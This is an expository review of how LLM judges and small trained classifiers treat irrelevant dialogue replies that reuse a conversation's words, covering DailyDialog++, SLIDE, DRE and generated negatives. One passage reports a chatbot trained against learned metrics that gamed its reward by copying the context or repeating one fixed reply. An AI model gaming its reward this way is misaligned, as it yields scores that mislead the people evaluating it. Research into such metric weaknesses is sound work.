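# How LLM judges of dialogue handle irrelevant replies that reuse the context's words

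## Replies that share words with a conversation but do not fit it

An LLM judge is a large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that researchers prompt to evaluate text in place of a human rater. Researchers who study open-domain dialogue systems, chatbots that converse on any topic, use such judges because human rating is expensive and hard to reproduce. The judge receives the conversation so far, called the context, and scores or classifies one candidate reply. Irrelevant replies that reuse the context's words are a hard test for these judges. A judge that relies on lexical overlap, the words a reply shares with the context, will accept them.

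Yang, Zhao and colleagues give an example in *Emphasising Structured Information* (2024, later version 2025). Someone wants a sightseeing recommendation, the suggestion is "great canyon", and the next question is "Is it worth seeing?" The reply being evaluated is "The movie was really good, it was worth watching it."

The word "worth" occurs in both the question and the reply, and "watching" is close in meaning to "seeing". The reply also resembles an answer, since it gives an opinion on whether something is worth the time. But "it" in the reply refers to a movie that nobody has mentioned, not to the canyon, so the person who asked still does not know whether to go. Yang and colleagues give a second reply to the same context, "Singapore is reportedly a very exciting place to live", which repeats the word "place". This reply is less clearly irrelevant because a generous reader could take it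 as a rival suggestion, although the question was about visiting a canyon and the reply is about living in a city.

### Positive responses, random negatives and adversarial negatives

The distinctions used in this field come largely from *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020). Later experiments take many of their replies from the paper's dataset, DailyDialog++.

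A positive response is a reply that people accept as a valid continuation of the context. A random negative is a reply taken from some other conversation. A few random negatives fit the context by chance. When Sai and colleagues had people check 500 of them, the checkers confirmed 95% as irrelevant. An adversarial negative is an irrelevant reply that someone has written to share words with the context. The writer can also use related words instead of repeating the context's own. For a context about acrobatics, these might be "flexibility" or "injuries", which often turn up near "acrobatics". The movie reply repeats "worth" from its context and adds the related word "watching".

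Random negatives make an easy test because they usually share no words with the context. A judge could reject most of them by counting matching words, without understanding what either speaker meant. Adversarial negatives reuse words from the context, so a judge cannot reject them this way.

One context allows many valid replies that differ in meaning, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. Sai and colleagues illustrate it with the context "I like dancing and swimming, what about you?" Both "I paint in my free time" and "I do not have time for hobbies right now" are good replies, but they have little in common, and the second names no hobby. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and word sequences that a reply shares with a reference reply written in advance, so a good reply that differs from the reference gets a low score. Comparing the reply with the context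 instead would not solve this, because "I paint in my free time" shares only the word "I" with the context it answers.

Relying on word overlap can therefore lead a judge to accept an irrelevant reply, such as the one about the movie, or reject a valid one, such as the remark about painting. The first error is called false acceptance and the second false rejection. A judge can avoid either error completely by giving the same verdict every time, so a low rate of one means little without the rate of the other. *DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on combining large and small models for dialogue evaluation, treats the variety of good replies and the overlap of bad ones with the context as separate obstacles.

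### What goes into the prompt

*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) divides a judge's prompt into four parts: a description of the task, the definition and criteria of the quality to rate, the sample, and a closing request for the rating. For dialogue, the sample is the context plus the reply. Some prompts also include a reference reply or a few correctly labeled examples.

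The prompt's last line can ask for a yes/no verdict. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, show open-source models a context and a reply, followed by the question "Is the response relevant to the context?" They take the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word and compute P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SLIDE*, allow the model to output only "Positive" or "Negative". Their prompt defines an adversarial negative and includes labelled examples, so the model is told about this kind of reply before it sees the one it has to judge.

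A rating prompt calls for a number instead, often from 1 to 5, and often for one quality at a time. Yang and colleagues use four:

- naturalness, how naturally written the reply is;
- coherence, how far it is "well-structured, logical, and meaningful";
- engagingness, how interesting it is;
- groundedness, how far it rests on facts present in the context.

Only the definition of groundedness mentions the context. The movie reply is a natural English sentence that is logical and meaningful on its own, so a judge could score it highly on several of these scales without mistaking it for an answer.

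The engagingness prompt in *SLIDE* includes a worked example in which a parent and a teacher discuss the parent's daughter, and the reply is "I enjoy listening jazz music in my free time." The example gives this reply 1, the top mark on a scale from 0 to 1. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same sentence as an example of an adversarial negative. The two uses are consistent because an irrelevant remark can be engaging, so a high engagingness rating is not a false acceptance. A rating accepts or rejects a reply only once someone chooses a cut-off, and even then only on the quality the scale describes. The *DRE* prompt combines the four criteria into a single overall score from 0 to 5, which leaves the weight given to irrelevance up to the model.

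### G-Eval, LLM-Eval and the prompt of Chiang and Lee

The later experiments use three rating designs from 2023 as baselines. *SLIDE* compares its method with G-Eval and Chiang and Lee's prompt, while Yang and colleagues compare theirs with G-Eval and LLM-Eval.

In G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, introduced, a person writes the task description and the criteria, and the model writes the rest of its own instructions. Liu and colleagues end the draft prompt with the line "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continues it with a numbered list of steps. That list then joins the prompt, which closes with a form for the model to fill in with a score only. Liu and colleagues noticed that models nearly always return whole numbers and that one number, such as 3, tends to dominate, which produces many ties. They therefore weight each possible score by its probability:

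score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is a possible score and p(sᵢ) is the probability that the model outputs it. GPT-4 did not expose these probabilities at the time, so the frequencies of scores in 20 sampled answers served as estimates. Twelve answers of 3 and eight of 4 would give 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4.

*LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) scores a reply on several dimensions with one call to the model. The prompt puts a format specification before the context and reply, and the model returns scores for content, grammar, relevance and appropriateness, on a scale of 0 to 5 or 0 to 100. The paper illustrates the output with a conversation about a cat that likes cream. One speaker warns against giving the cat too much, and the other replies that it gets only a little as a treat. The sample output gives this reply 4.0 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance. The example is there to show the format and is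 not a measured result, but a relevance cut-off at the middle of the scale would reject this reply even though it is a good one.

The third design came from a proposal to replace human raters with a model while changing as little else as possible. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave models the same instructions, samples and questions that human raters received. Each question ended with a scale from 1 to 5, the model answered in free text, and simple rules extracted the number. They first tested this on short stories and on sentences altered to fool text classifiers, but not on dialogue. In their follow-up paper, which included dialogue, they found that ChatGPT's ratings usually agreed better with people's when the prompt left the answer's form open than when it demanded only a score. Oddly, the model mostly returned just a number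 in both cases.

### Accuracy by class and correlation with people

One of the two main ways researchers check a judge against human opinion is to count its correct verdicts separately for replies labeled positive and replies labeled negative. The judge's false acceptance rate is the share of negatives it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of positives it rejects. If the test has equal numbers of positives and negatives, overall accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two rates. On such a test, a judge that accepts everything and a judge that rejects everything both score 50%, so overall accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes.

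When people have rated the replies on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the human score for reply i, yᵢ is the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how closely the judge's ranking of the replies matches the human ranking. Sai and colleagues use Pearson's coefficient with yes/no labels coded as 1 and 0, a special case called the point-biserial correlation.

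A toy example shows what a correlation leaves out. The six replies below come from the prompts in *SLIDE* and all belong to the conversation about the daughter, in which one speaker asks whether something is wrong, the teacher answers "I enjoy having your daughter in my class", and the first speaker is glad to hear it. The first three replies are positive responses and the last three are adversarial negatives. The scores are invented, and a score of 3 or more counts as accepting the reply.

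| Reply | Content word in common | People | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She is so brilliant." | none | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| "She answers all my questions." | none | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| "I was shocked to know that she is your daughter." | daughter | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| "I enjoy listening jazz music in my free time." | enjoy | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| "I need pin drop silence in the class." | class | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
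| "This is the wrong method to solve the problem." | wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **False acceptances** | | | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **False rejections** | | | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Pearson correlation with people** | | | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Judge A accepts two of the three adversarial negatives. Judge B rejects all three, but also rejects two good replies. Their correlations with the human scores are identical, and Spearman's coefficient is also 0.45 for both. Someone who saw only that figure and knew that half the test consisted of adversarial negatives might wrongly conclude that Judge B, like Judge A, had trouble with them.

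A high correlation can also mislead. Judge C separates good replies from bad ones perfectly and has a correlation of 1.00, yet it rejects every reply at the chosen cut-off because all its scores are low. Correlation does not change when all scores shift down by the same amount. With a cut-off of 1.5, Judge C would make no errors.

Published papers disagree about how well LLM judges handle adversarial negatives. Yang and colleagues write that the models "still face challenges in effectively handling adversarial negative examples", and their main evidence is a set of correlations. In *SLIDE*, Zhao and colleagues credit models such as GPT-4 with "robust capabilities in recognising adversarial negative responses" and say the weakness is in handling varied positive responses. Their evidence is accuracy on each class. Bohao Yang and Kun Zhao are joint first authors of both papers, and both papers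 draw on DailyDialog++, so differences in research group or source material do not readily explain the conflict. The experiments need to establish how often LLM judges accept adversarial negatives and, if they seldom do, whether their errors fall on good replies instead.

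## The 2020 dataset that fooled small trained judges

The belief that adversarial negatives are hard for automatic judges predates LLM judges. It comes from experiments on small trained judges, models of roughly 30 to 240 million parameters that learned from labeled examples to tell valid replies from invalid ones. The best judge that Sai and colleagues tested in 2020 classified about 88% of replies correctly when the irrelevant ones were random negatives, but only 66.75% when they were adversarial negatives.

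### How annotators wrote the replies in DailyDialog++

DailyDialog++ extends DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations, and gives each context five positive responses. For each adversarial negative, an annotator picked words from the context and wrote an irrelevant reply using those words, their synonyms, their homonyms (words with the same form but another meaning) or words that often occur alongside them. Two people then validated each reply, and a third made a final check. The dataset has five adversarial negatives for each of 11,429 contexts, or just over 57,000 in all.

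In one of the paper's examples, one speaker boasts that doing 30 push-ups a minute is a piece of cake, and the other thinks it is impossible. An offer to demonstrate would be a good reply. In one adversarial negative, the speaker uses "push up" as an ordinary verb, telling the listener to push up the window and look out for a minute. In another, the speaker takes the idiom literally and offers a piece of cake before the gym. Neither reply addresses the doubt about the 30 push-ups, but both share more words with the conversation than "Watch me" would.

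### The similarity shortcut

Before DailyDialog++, researchers usually trained a judge on one valid reply per context and several random negatives. Valid replies mostly stay on the subject of the conversation, and random negatives mostly do not. A judge can therefore get most of the training examples right by accepting any reply close in subject to the context, and training does little to teach it anything more. This rule also works on a test with random negatives, so adversarial negatives are needed to expose the problem.

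*PNEG* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022), a paper on generating such replies automatically, measured how similar they are to their contexts. It used Sentence-BERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related content get similar lists. The average similarity between context and reply was 0.256 for positive responses, 0.242 for the adversarial negatives of DailyDialog++ and 0.078 for random negatives. A judge could use similarity to tell positives from random negatives much of the time, but similarity would be almost no help in telling positives from adversarial negatives.

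Lee and colleagues also trained a judge on random negatives alone. They built it on BERT, a Google language model that underlies many small trained judges. On its raw scale, where higher means more relevant, positive responses averaged 2.78, adversarial negatives −0.28 and random negatives −2.75. If the judge had relied only on similarity as Sentence-BERT measures it, the adversarial negatives should have scored almost as high as the positives. They scored a little under halfway between random negatives and positives, so the judge had learned something more than similarity.

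Systems that choose a chatbot's next reply from a list of candidates show the same tendency. In *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?*, Whang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed that a BERT-based selector tended to score a reply related to the conversation's topic above the reply that actually came next. They point to one of BERT's original training tasks, predicting whether one sentence follows another, which mainly teaches the model to notice a change of topic. If they are right, BERT learns a version of the shortcut before it is trained on dialogue.

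### How five trained judges did

Sai and colleagues tested five judges on contexts held out from training:

- DEB, their own judge, is BERT trained further on a corpus of 727 million pairs of context and reply from Reddit, with an equal number of random negatives.
- BERT+DNN feeds BERT's representations of the text into a small additional network.
- The BERT regressor is BERT fine-tuned to score a reply with the help of a reference reply.
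- RUBER, with 34 million parameters, compares a reply with both the context and a reference.
- RUBER-Large is a version of RUBER with 236 million parameters.

All five finished their training on DailyDialog++ with random negatives only. Each scored replies from 0 to 1, and a reply counted as accepted if it scored above 0.5. The rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Judge | Random negatives accepted | Adversarial negatives accepted | Positive responses rejected |
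|---|---|---|---|
| BERT regressor | 28.5% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| BERT+DNN | 44.1% | 73.2% | 6.5% |
| RUBER | 21.2% | 47.6% | 22.5% |
| RUBER-Large | 17.0% | 43.9% | 18.3% |
| DEB | 11.3% | 54.4% | 12.1% |

Each judge faced the same positive responses in both tests, so its accuracy fell only because it accepted more negative ones. DEB was the best judge against random negatives, but it accepted adversarial negatives almost five times as often. DEB and BERT+DNN accepted most of the adversarial negatives. The other three judges rejected more than half, although Sai and colleagues write that the models accepted most of them. BERT+DNN's acceptance rate of 73.2% also overstates the effect of borrowed words, because it accepted 44.1% of random negatives too.

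DEB started from the released BERT model, which had no dialogue training and reached 72.65% accuracy against random negatives and 58.10% against adversarial ones. Training on the Reddit pairs raised the first figure to 84.16% but the second only to 59.82%, as one would expect if the training mostly strengthened the shortcut. A last round of training on DailyDialog++ with random negatives raised them to 88.29% and 66.75%.

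The rise in accuracy from 58.10% to 66.75% came from accepting more good replies, not from catching more adversarial negatives. The finished DEB accepted 87.9% of the good replies, but it also accepted 54.4% of the adversarial negatives, compared with just over 52% for BERT as released. The accuracy figure alone would wrongly suggest that DEB had become better at handling adversarial negatives.

Some of these judges were also largely insensitive to word order. When Sai and colleagues reversed the words in the positive responses, which makes them ungrammatical, DEB still accepted 60.0% of them and BERT+DNN 80.4%.

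In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in a different set of judges by training a chatbot to maximize the judges' scores. The chatbot often ended up copying parts of the context. Deriu and colleagues then scored plain copies of the context. On DailyDialog conversations, the copies scored higher than human replies on five of the six automatic scores tested.

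The chatbot could also score highly without borrowing words from each new context. In other runs, it settled on one fixed reply for every conversation. A judge called MAUDE gave "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" an average of 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.898 for human replies.

### Retraining with adversarial negatives

If the shortcut comes from the training data, adding adversarial negatives to that data should weaken it. Sai and colleagues retrained each judge on DailyDialog++ with adversarial negatives alone and with both random and adversarial negatives. Each cell below gives accuracy against random negatives, then against adversarial negatives.

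| Judge | Trained on random negatives | Trained on adversarial negatives | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT regressor | 73.40% / 67.57% | 69.89% / 75.92% | 72.77% / 74.55% |
| BERT+DNN | 74.67% / 60.14% | 60.49% / 87.67% | 73.87% / 86.61% |
| RUBER | 78.18% / 64.96% | 70.82% / 76.50% | 75.11% / 83.88% |
| RUBER-Large | 82.35% / 68.94% | 63.99% / 90.49% | 79.91% / 86.54% |
| DEB | 88.29% / 66.75% | 86.24% / 82.04% | 88.67% / 92.65% |

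Training on both kinds of negatives gave the best overall results, and DEB reached 92.65% against adversarial negatives. But the middle column makes it doubtful that the judges had learned to recognize relevance. BERT+DNN, trained only on adversarial negatives, got 87.67% of replies right on the adversarial test but 60.49% on the random one, and RUBER-Large shows the same pattern. Random negatives should be easier, because a judge that can detect that the window reply does not answer the doubt about push-ups should easily reject a remark from an unrelated conversation.

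More likely, these judges learned to recognize the style of the adversarial negatives. Annotators wrote those replies by following set instructions, so the replies may share traits, such as a forced use of the context's words. The adversarial negatives are also longer on average than the positive responses. Random negatives are ordinary replies from other conversations, so a judge that relied on the shared traits would accept them. Even when trained on both kinds, DEB did better on the adversarial test than on the random one, which would be surprising if adversarial replies were harder to tell from good ones. The experiments do not show which traits the judges picked up.

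DEB also needed very few examples. Adding adversarial negatives for about 100 contexts, 1% of those available for training, raised the share of adversarial negatives it rejected from 45.6% to 70.85%. Perhaps DEB had already learned from Reddit what a relevant reply looks like and needed only a small correction to use that knowledge. It lost only two points on the random test when its last round of training used adversarial negatives alone. But the 500 replies written for those 100 contexts may also be enough for DEB to learn a style that adversarial negatives share.

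### Generating adversarial negatives automatically

Writing these replies by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for ways to generate training data. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, 2021) proposed two methods, both built on GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-4.

The mask-and-fill method takes a reply that fits the context, blanks out at least two parts, and has the model fill the gaps based on a different, randomly chosen conversation. For the question "Did you enjoy your stay at our hotel?", it turned a reply about enjoying the hotel into one about enjoying "the marriage". To avoid accidentally producing a valid reply, the method bars the original words from the gaps and makes closely related words a hundred times less likely.

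The keyword-guided method writes a new reply instead. GPT-2 first learns to write replies from a context and a few keywords. It then receives keywords from the target conversation and a random context. In one example, the conversation asks how long it took to get a license, and the generated reply is "We will bring our license and documents." A variant called Key-sem sometimes swaps a keyword for a related one, such as "holidays" for "christmas", so that the reply can be close to the context without repeating its words.

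Gupta and colleagues trained BERT judges on random negatives mixed with replies from each source, and tested them on DailyDialog++. Accuracy on the adversarial test was 77.82% with random negatives alone, and rose to 87.02% with Key-sem replies added, 87.45% with mask-and-fill replies and 91.22% with human-written adversarial negatives. The judge trained on random negatives alone scored well above DEB's 66.75%, although neither had been deliberately trained on adversarial negatives. How badly a small judge fails on these replies therefore depends a good deal on how it was built and trained.

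Training on human-written adversarial negatives gave the best score on DailyDialog++ but not the best agreement with people's ratings of reply quality. Gupta and colleagues gathered 1,500 such ratings, mostly of replies from real dialogue systems. The Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.296 for the judge trained on random negatives, 0.348 with human-written adversarial negatives and 0.382 with Key-sem, though the gap between the last two is small.

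Gupta and colleagues suggest that judges trained on human-written replies do well on DailyDialog++ because annotators wrote the training and test replies in the same way. They say dialogue systems make different mistakes, which human writers find hard to imitate. For example, a system asked "What starting salary would you expect here?" may answer "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary," which suits the conversation but belongs to the other speaker.

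Whichever training set was used, the judges still wrongly rejected some indirect answers. To the question "Will you join us for the concert?", the reply "It is supposed to rain this week" is a reasonable way to hesitate, but the judges gave it a low score. Gupta and colleagues write that recognizing such answers takes social knowledge and common sense.

A year later, Lee and colleagues used a large language model, GPT-3, to write the replies. In their method, PNEG, they showed GPT-3 two contexts from DailyDialog++ with the adversarial negatives that annotators had written for them, then gave it a new context and asked for "five irrelevant responses containing keywords" of that context. When they replaced "irrelevant" with "negative", GPT-3 wrote emotionally negative replies.

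Lee and colleagues tested the replies by training models to pick the positive response from six candidates, five of them adversarial negatives. A BERT model picked correctly 67.4% of the time after training with random negatives alone, 85.6% with mask-and-fill, 93.7% with PNEG and 95.4% with human-written replies. PNEG needed little human work, since drawing GPT-3's examples from only nine contexts gave 93.8%, against 94.1% when they came from all 9,259 training contexts. Replies for one context cost about three cents, roughly a tenth of what people would have cost. Lee and colleagues report that training on adversarial negatives can lower performance on random ones, which they list as a limitation. In their results, this happened with only one of three models, ELECTRA, which fell from 89.3% to 87.3%, while the other two stayed about the same.

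Lee and colleagues also asked people to label 500 negatives from each source as hard, no harder than random negatives, or in fact valid.

| Source | Hard | Like random negatives | Valid after all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 51.2% | 47.4% | 1.4% |
| PNEG | 52.2% | 43.6% | 4.2% |
| Mask-and-fill | 41.0% | 56.6% | 2.4% |

By this count, almost half of the human-written adversarial negatives are not especially deceptive. One context in DailyDialog++ is a marriage proposal whose speaker has asked five times and wants to share "the rest of my life". In one adversarial negative for it, the speaker wants to get some homework done by five and then rest. The reply reuses "want", "five" and "rest", but it clearly doesn't answer the proposal. A judge can reject replies like this by detecting the change of subject, so a good score on DailyDialog++ does not prove that it would catch the more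 deceptive ones.

The replies that turned out to be valid cause the opposite problem, because a judge that accepts them gets marked wrong. PNEG produced them about three times as often as human writers did. In one of the paper's examples, a friend tells someone to prepare for a job interview, and the person asks "How?" GPT-3's first supposedly irrelevant reply is "I don't know how to handle an interview," which a friend might well say.

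### From trained judges to LLM judges

These results shaped what researchers expected of LLM judges. Yang and colleagues begin with the finding that judges trained on random negatives favor replies similar to the context, then raise the same concern about LLM judges. *DRE*, a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, still cites the 2020 dataset in its introduction to show that such replies are hard to judge. DailyDialog++ also remained the main source of test data. Yang and colleagues call it the only public dataset with human-written adversarial negatives, and they used replies generated by GPT-4 for other conversations.

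The 2020 results are weak evidence of how an LLM judge will behave. The small judges learned what counts as a valid reply from labeled examples in which similarity to the context nearly always gave the right answer. An LLM judge gets the task from its prompt and doesn't need to be trained on random negatives first. Something else could still make it favor replies that repeat the context's words, but only a test on LLM judges can show whether that happens. When Zhao and colleagues ran such a test for *SLIDE*, GPT-4 rejected 97.40% of the adversarial negatives in DailyDialog++. DEB rejected 45.6% before it was trained on any adversarial negatives.

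## GPT-4 as a yes/no classifier: few bad replies accepted, many good ones rejected

GPT-4 rejected almost every adversarial negative in that test, but it also rejected 19.57% of the positive responses. DEB, trained on random negatives alone, had made the opposite error of accepting bad replies. An LLM judge can therefore make many mistakes on DailyDialog++ even if it rarely accepts irrelevant replies that reuse the context's words.

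### The test and its results

The test portion of DailyDialog++ has 1,142 contexts, with 5,710 positive responses and 5,710 adversarial negatives. In *SLIDE*, Zhao and colleagues had November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with Google's Gemini, label replies from the dataset as "Positive" or "Negative". *DRE*, also by Zhao and colleagues, reprints those figures and adds Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, so it extends the first test but does not replicate it.

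They compared the LLMs with a small trained judge of their own. It uses DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters, and it learned from the positive responses and adversarial negatives in the training portion of the dataset. Training moved the judge's numerical representation of each positive response closer to that of its context and moved adversarial negatives further away. The finished judge combines two measurements into one score:

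score = 1 − s_d + s_p

Here s_d is the distance between the context and the reply, rescaled from 0 to 1, and s_p is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is positive. The judge accepts a reply if the score is at least 0.5.

| Judge | Positives accepted | Adversarial negatives rejected | Overall accuracy | Good replies rejected, of 5 | Bad replies accepted, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
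| GPT-3.5 | 59.36% | 91.01% | 75.18% | 2.03 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 80.43% | 97.40% | 88.91% | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Gemini | 80.62% | 95.13% | 87.86% | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.77% | 96.05% | 88.41% | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Small trained judge | 91.83% | 90.28% | 91.05% | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The last two columns show each error rate multiplied by five, because each context has five good replies and five bad ones. On average, GPT-4 wrongly rejects about one good reply per context and wrongly accepts about one bad reply in every eight contexts. The small trained judge makes each kind of error about once in every two contexts.

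All four LLMs tend to accept few bad replies but reject many good ones. GPT-3.5 rejected two in five good replies and accepted only 8.99% of the adversarial negatives, a lower rate than any of the five small judges from 2020 had when trained only on random negatives.

Some of GPT-4's few false acceptances may be correct. Lee and colleagues found that 1.4% of the human-written adversarial negatives they checked were valid replies. If GPT-4 accepts such replies as often as it accepts other good ones, they account for about 1.1 of the 2.6 percentage points of false acceptances. This estimate is rough because the 1.4% represents only seven replies.

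### Ability and strictness

A judge may reject good replies because it cannot tell them from bad ones. It may also tell them apart well enough but set too high a bar for acceptance. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, distinguishes these two causes.

The theory assumes that each reply gives the judge an impression of how well it fits the context. Good replies produce higher impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge accepts every reply whose impression exceeds some cut-off. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, two error rates are enough to recover both the distance between the groups and the position of the cut-off:

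d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of positive responses that the judge accepts, and F is the share of adversarial negatives it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is about 1.96. d′ measures how well the judge tells the two groups apart, as the distance between its average impressions of them in standard deviations. A judge that guesses has a d′ of 0. c measures strictness. It is 0 when the judge makes both errors at equal rates, positive when it rejects too readily, and negative when it accepts too readily.

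For GPT-4, H is 0.8043 and F is 0.0260, so z(H) is 0.857 and z(F) is −1.943. This gives a d′ of 2.80 and a c of 0.54. Neither *SLIDE* nor *DRE* contains this analysis; the values below are calculated from the accuracies in the two papers. The last column gives the overall accuracy each judge would reach with the same ability and a c of 0.

| Judge | Ability (d′) | Strictness (c) | Accuracy at c = 0 |
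|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.58 | 0.55 | 78.5% |
| GPT-4 | 2.80 | 0.54 | 91.9% |
| Gemini | 2.52 | 0.40 | 89.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.63 | 0.44 | 90.5% |
| Small trained judge | 2.69 | −0.05 | 91.1% |

GPT-4 is nearly as good as the small trained judge at telling good replies from bad ones, and differs mainly in being stricter. With the small judge's cut-off, GPT-4 would accept about 92.6% of the good replies and 8.8% of the bad ones, close to the small judge's 91.8% and 9.7%. The small judge's lead in overall accuracy, which Zhao and colleagues emphasize, would disappear. GPT-3.5 is about as strict as GPT-4 but much worse at telling good replies from bad, so it would still misjudge more than a fifth of the replies with a more lenient cut-off.

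The small judge's balance between the two errors comes partly from tuning. In *DRE*, Zhao and colleagues tried several thresholds on DailyDialog++ and found that 0.5 gave the highest accuracy. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad replies, the most accurate threshold is usually near the point where the two error rates match. The LLMs were not tuned this way because each returned a single word.

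The small judge's ability figure may also be high partly because it learned the style of the annotators' replies, as some judges from 2020 seem to have done. It trained on more than 46,000 replies of each kind, and DEB reached 92.65% after comparable training. GPT-4 had only five examples in its prompt. On replies from other sources, the small judge's ability might fall well below GPT-4's.

One pair of error rates per judge is not enough to check the assumption that both bell curves have the same width. It may also be hard to change a judge's strictness without changing its ability. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applied the theory to three LLMs that had to separate correct from incorrect factual answers. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, shifted the models' strictness but also increased their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect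 ones. A prompt that made GPT-4 more lenient might likewise change how well it separates good replies from bad, so the 91.9% is only an estimate.

When a judge returns a probability, the user can set its strictness by choosing the threshold for accepting an answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used LLM judges to reward smaller models for answering factual questions correctly or saying "I don't know". At the default threshold of 0.5, one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones. Yue and Vance then raised the threshold to above 0.98, so that the judge accepted only 35%. It now rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave that answer a 0.96 probability of being correct.

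Some of GPT-4's rejections in *SLIDE* may be similar cases, in which the model judged a reply probably valid but still answered "Negative". The probabilities of the two answer words would show this and allow an adjustable threshold. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues had already used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" this way in 2023.

Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the false rejections to the one-to-many problem, writing that LLMs struggle with "semantically diverse positive responses". That problem usually affects judges that compare a reply with a reference, and the classification prompt contains no reference. GPT-4 might still reject the more unusual good replies, but the accuracies don't show which replies it rejected. If strictness is the main cause, a more lenient standard would recover many of the rejected good replies without help from a small judge.

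Some of the rejected replies may also not be very good. One positive response to the conversation about the daughter is "I would love to hear that she knows every rules and regulation." Its grammar is faulty, and it only loosely fits what came before. Annotators verified the positive responses when they built the dataset, but a new group of people would probably reject a few of them. Without knowing how many, we can't tell how much of GPT-4's 19.57% is error.

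### What false rejections do to a chatbot's score

A common use of an LLM judge is to estimate what share of a chatbot's replies are good. *SLIDE* tests the judges on equal numbers of good and bad replies, but a competent chatbot produces mostly good ones, and false rejections then do more damage. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out how the two errors distort such an estimate. If θ is the true share of good replies, the share that the judge accepts will on average be

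accepted share = θ × H + (1 − θ) × F

If 90% of a chatbot's replies are good and the rest resemble adversarial negatives, GPT-4's error rates imply that it would accept 0.9 × 0.8043 + 0.1 × 0.0260, or about 73%, of all replies. The small trained judge would accept about 84% and GPT-3.5 about 54%. Of the replies that GPT-4 rejected, 64% would be good, so a developer who read them to find the chatbot's faults would mostly be reading good replies.

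If H and F are known, the true share follows from the same equation:

θ = (accepted share − F) / (H − F)

For the chatbot above, the correction turns 73% back into 90%. It requires human-labelled replies to estimate the two rates, and it assumes that the rates stay the same from one chatbot to the next. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption in a similar method for judging feedback on students' programs, and calls it a strong one. In dialogue, it could fail if one chatbot gives plain answers and another gives equally good but more indirect ones. A strict judge might reject more of the second chatbot's replies and wrongly rank it lower.

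Yue and Vance found this kind of unevenness with factual questions. At the 35% setting, their judges accepted 54–92% of the correct answers about capitals of present-day states but only 13–45% of those about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The rejections also affected the models trained on them. One model had known 187 of the former-state capitals, and after training with the Qwen judge it answered "I don't know" to 98% of them. Its overall accuracy and rate of "I don't know" did not show this. GPT-4's 80.43% is also an average, so it could hide a kind of good reply that GPT-4 nearly always rejects.

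### The prompt describes the trick

The prompt in *SLIDE* described the kind of bad reply the LLMs should expect. It defines a positive response in one short sentence, as a reply that is valid for the context, but it describes adversarial negatives at length and even explains how to write them. The passage on adversarial negatives matches the prompt Zhao and colleagues used to generate new ones with GPT-4, so they seem to have reused the text.

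Five labeled examples follow. All but the fourth belong to the conversation in which a teacher praises someone's daughter.

| Example reply | Label in the prompt | Relation to the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| "She is so brilliant." | Positive | A new reply |
| "I enjoy having your daughter in my class." | Positive | Exact copy of the teacher's line |
| "I'm glad to hear it." | Positive | Exact copy of the last line |
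| "I pushed the problem aside; at present it was insoluble." | Negative | Reuses "problem" from a conversation about picking up a friend |
| A remark that the CCTV camera in the class had something wrong with it | Negative | Reuses "something wrong" and "class" |

The second and third labels are strange because the teacher, who speaks next, would be repeating either their own previous line or the one they have just heard. Neither reply moves the conversation on, and most people would probably call both poor.

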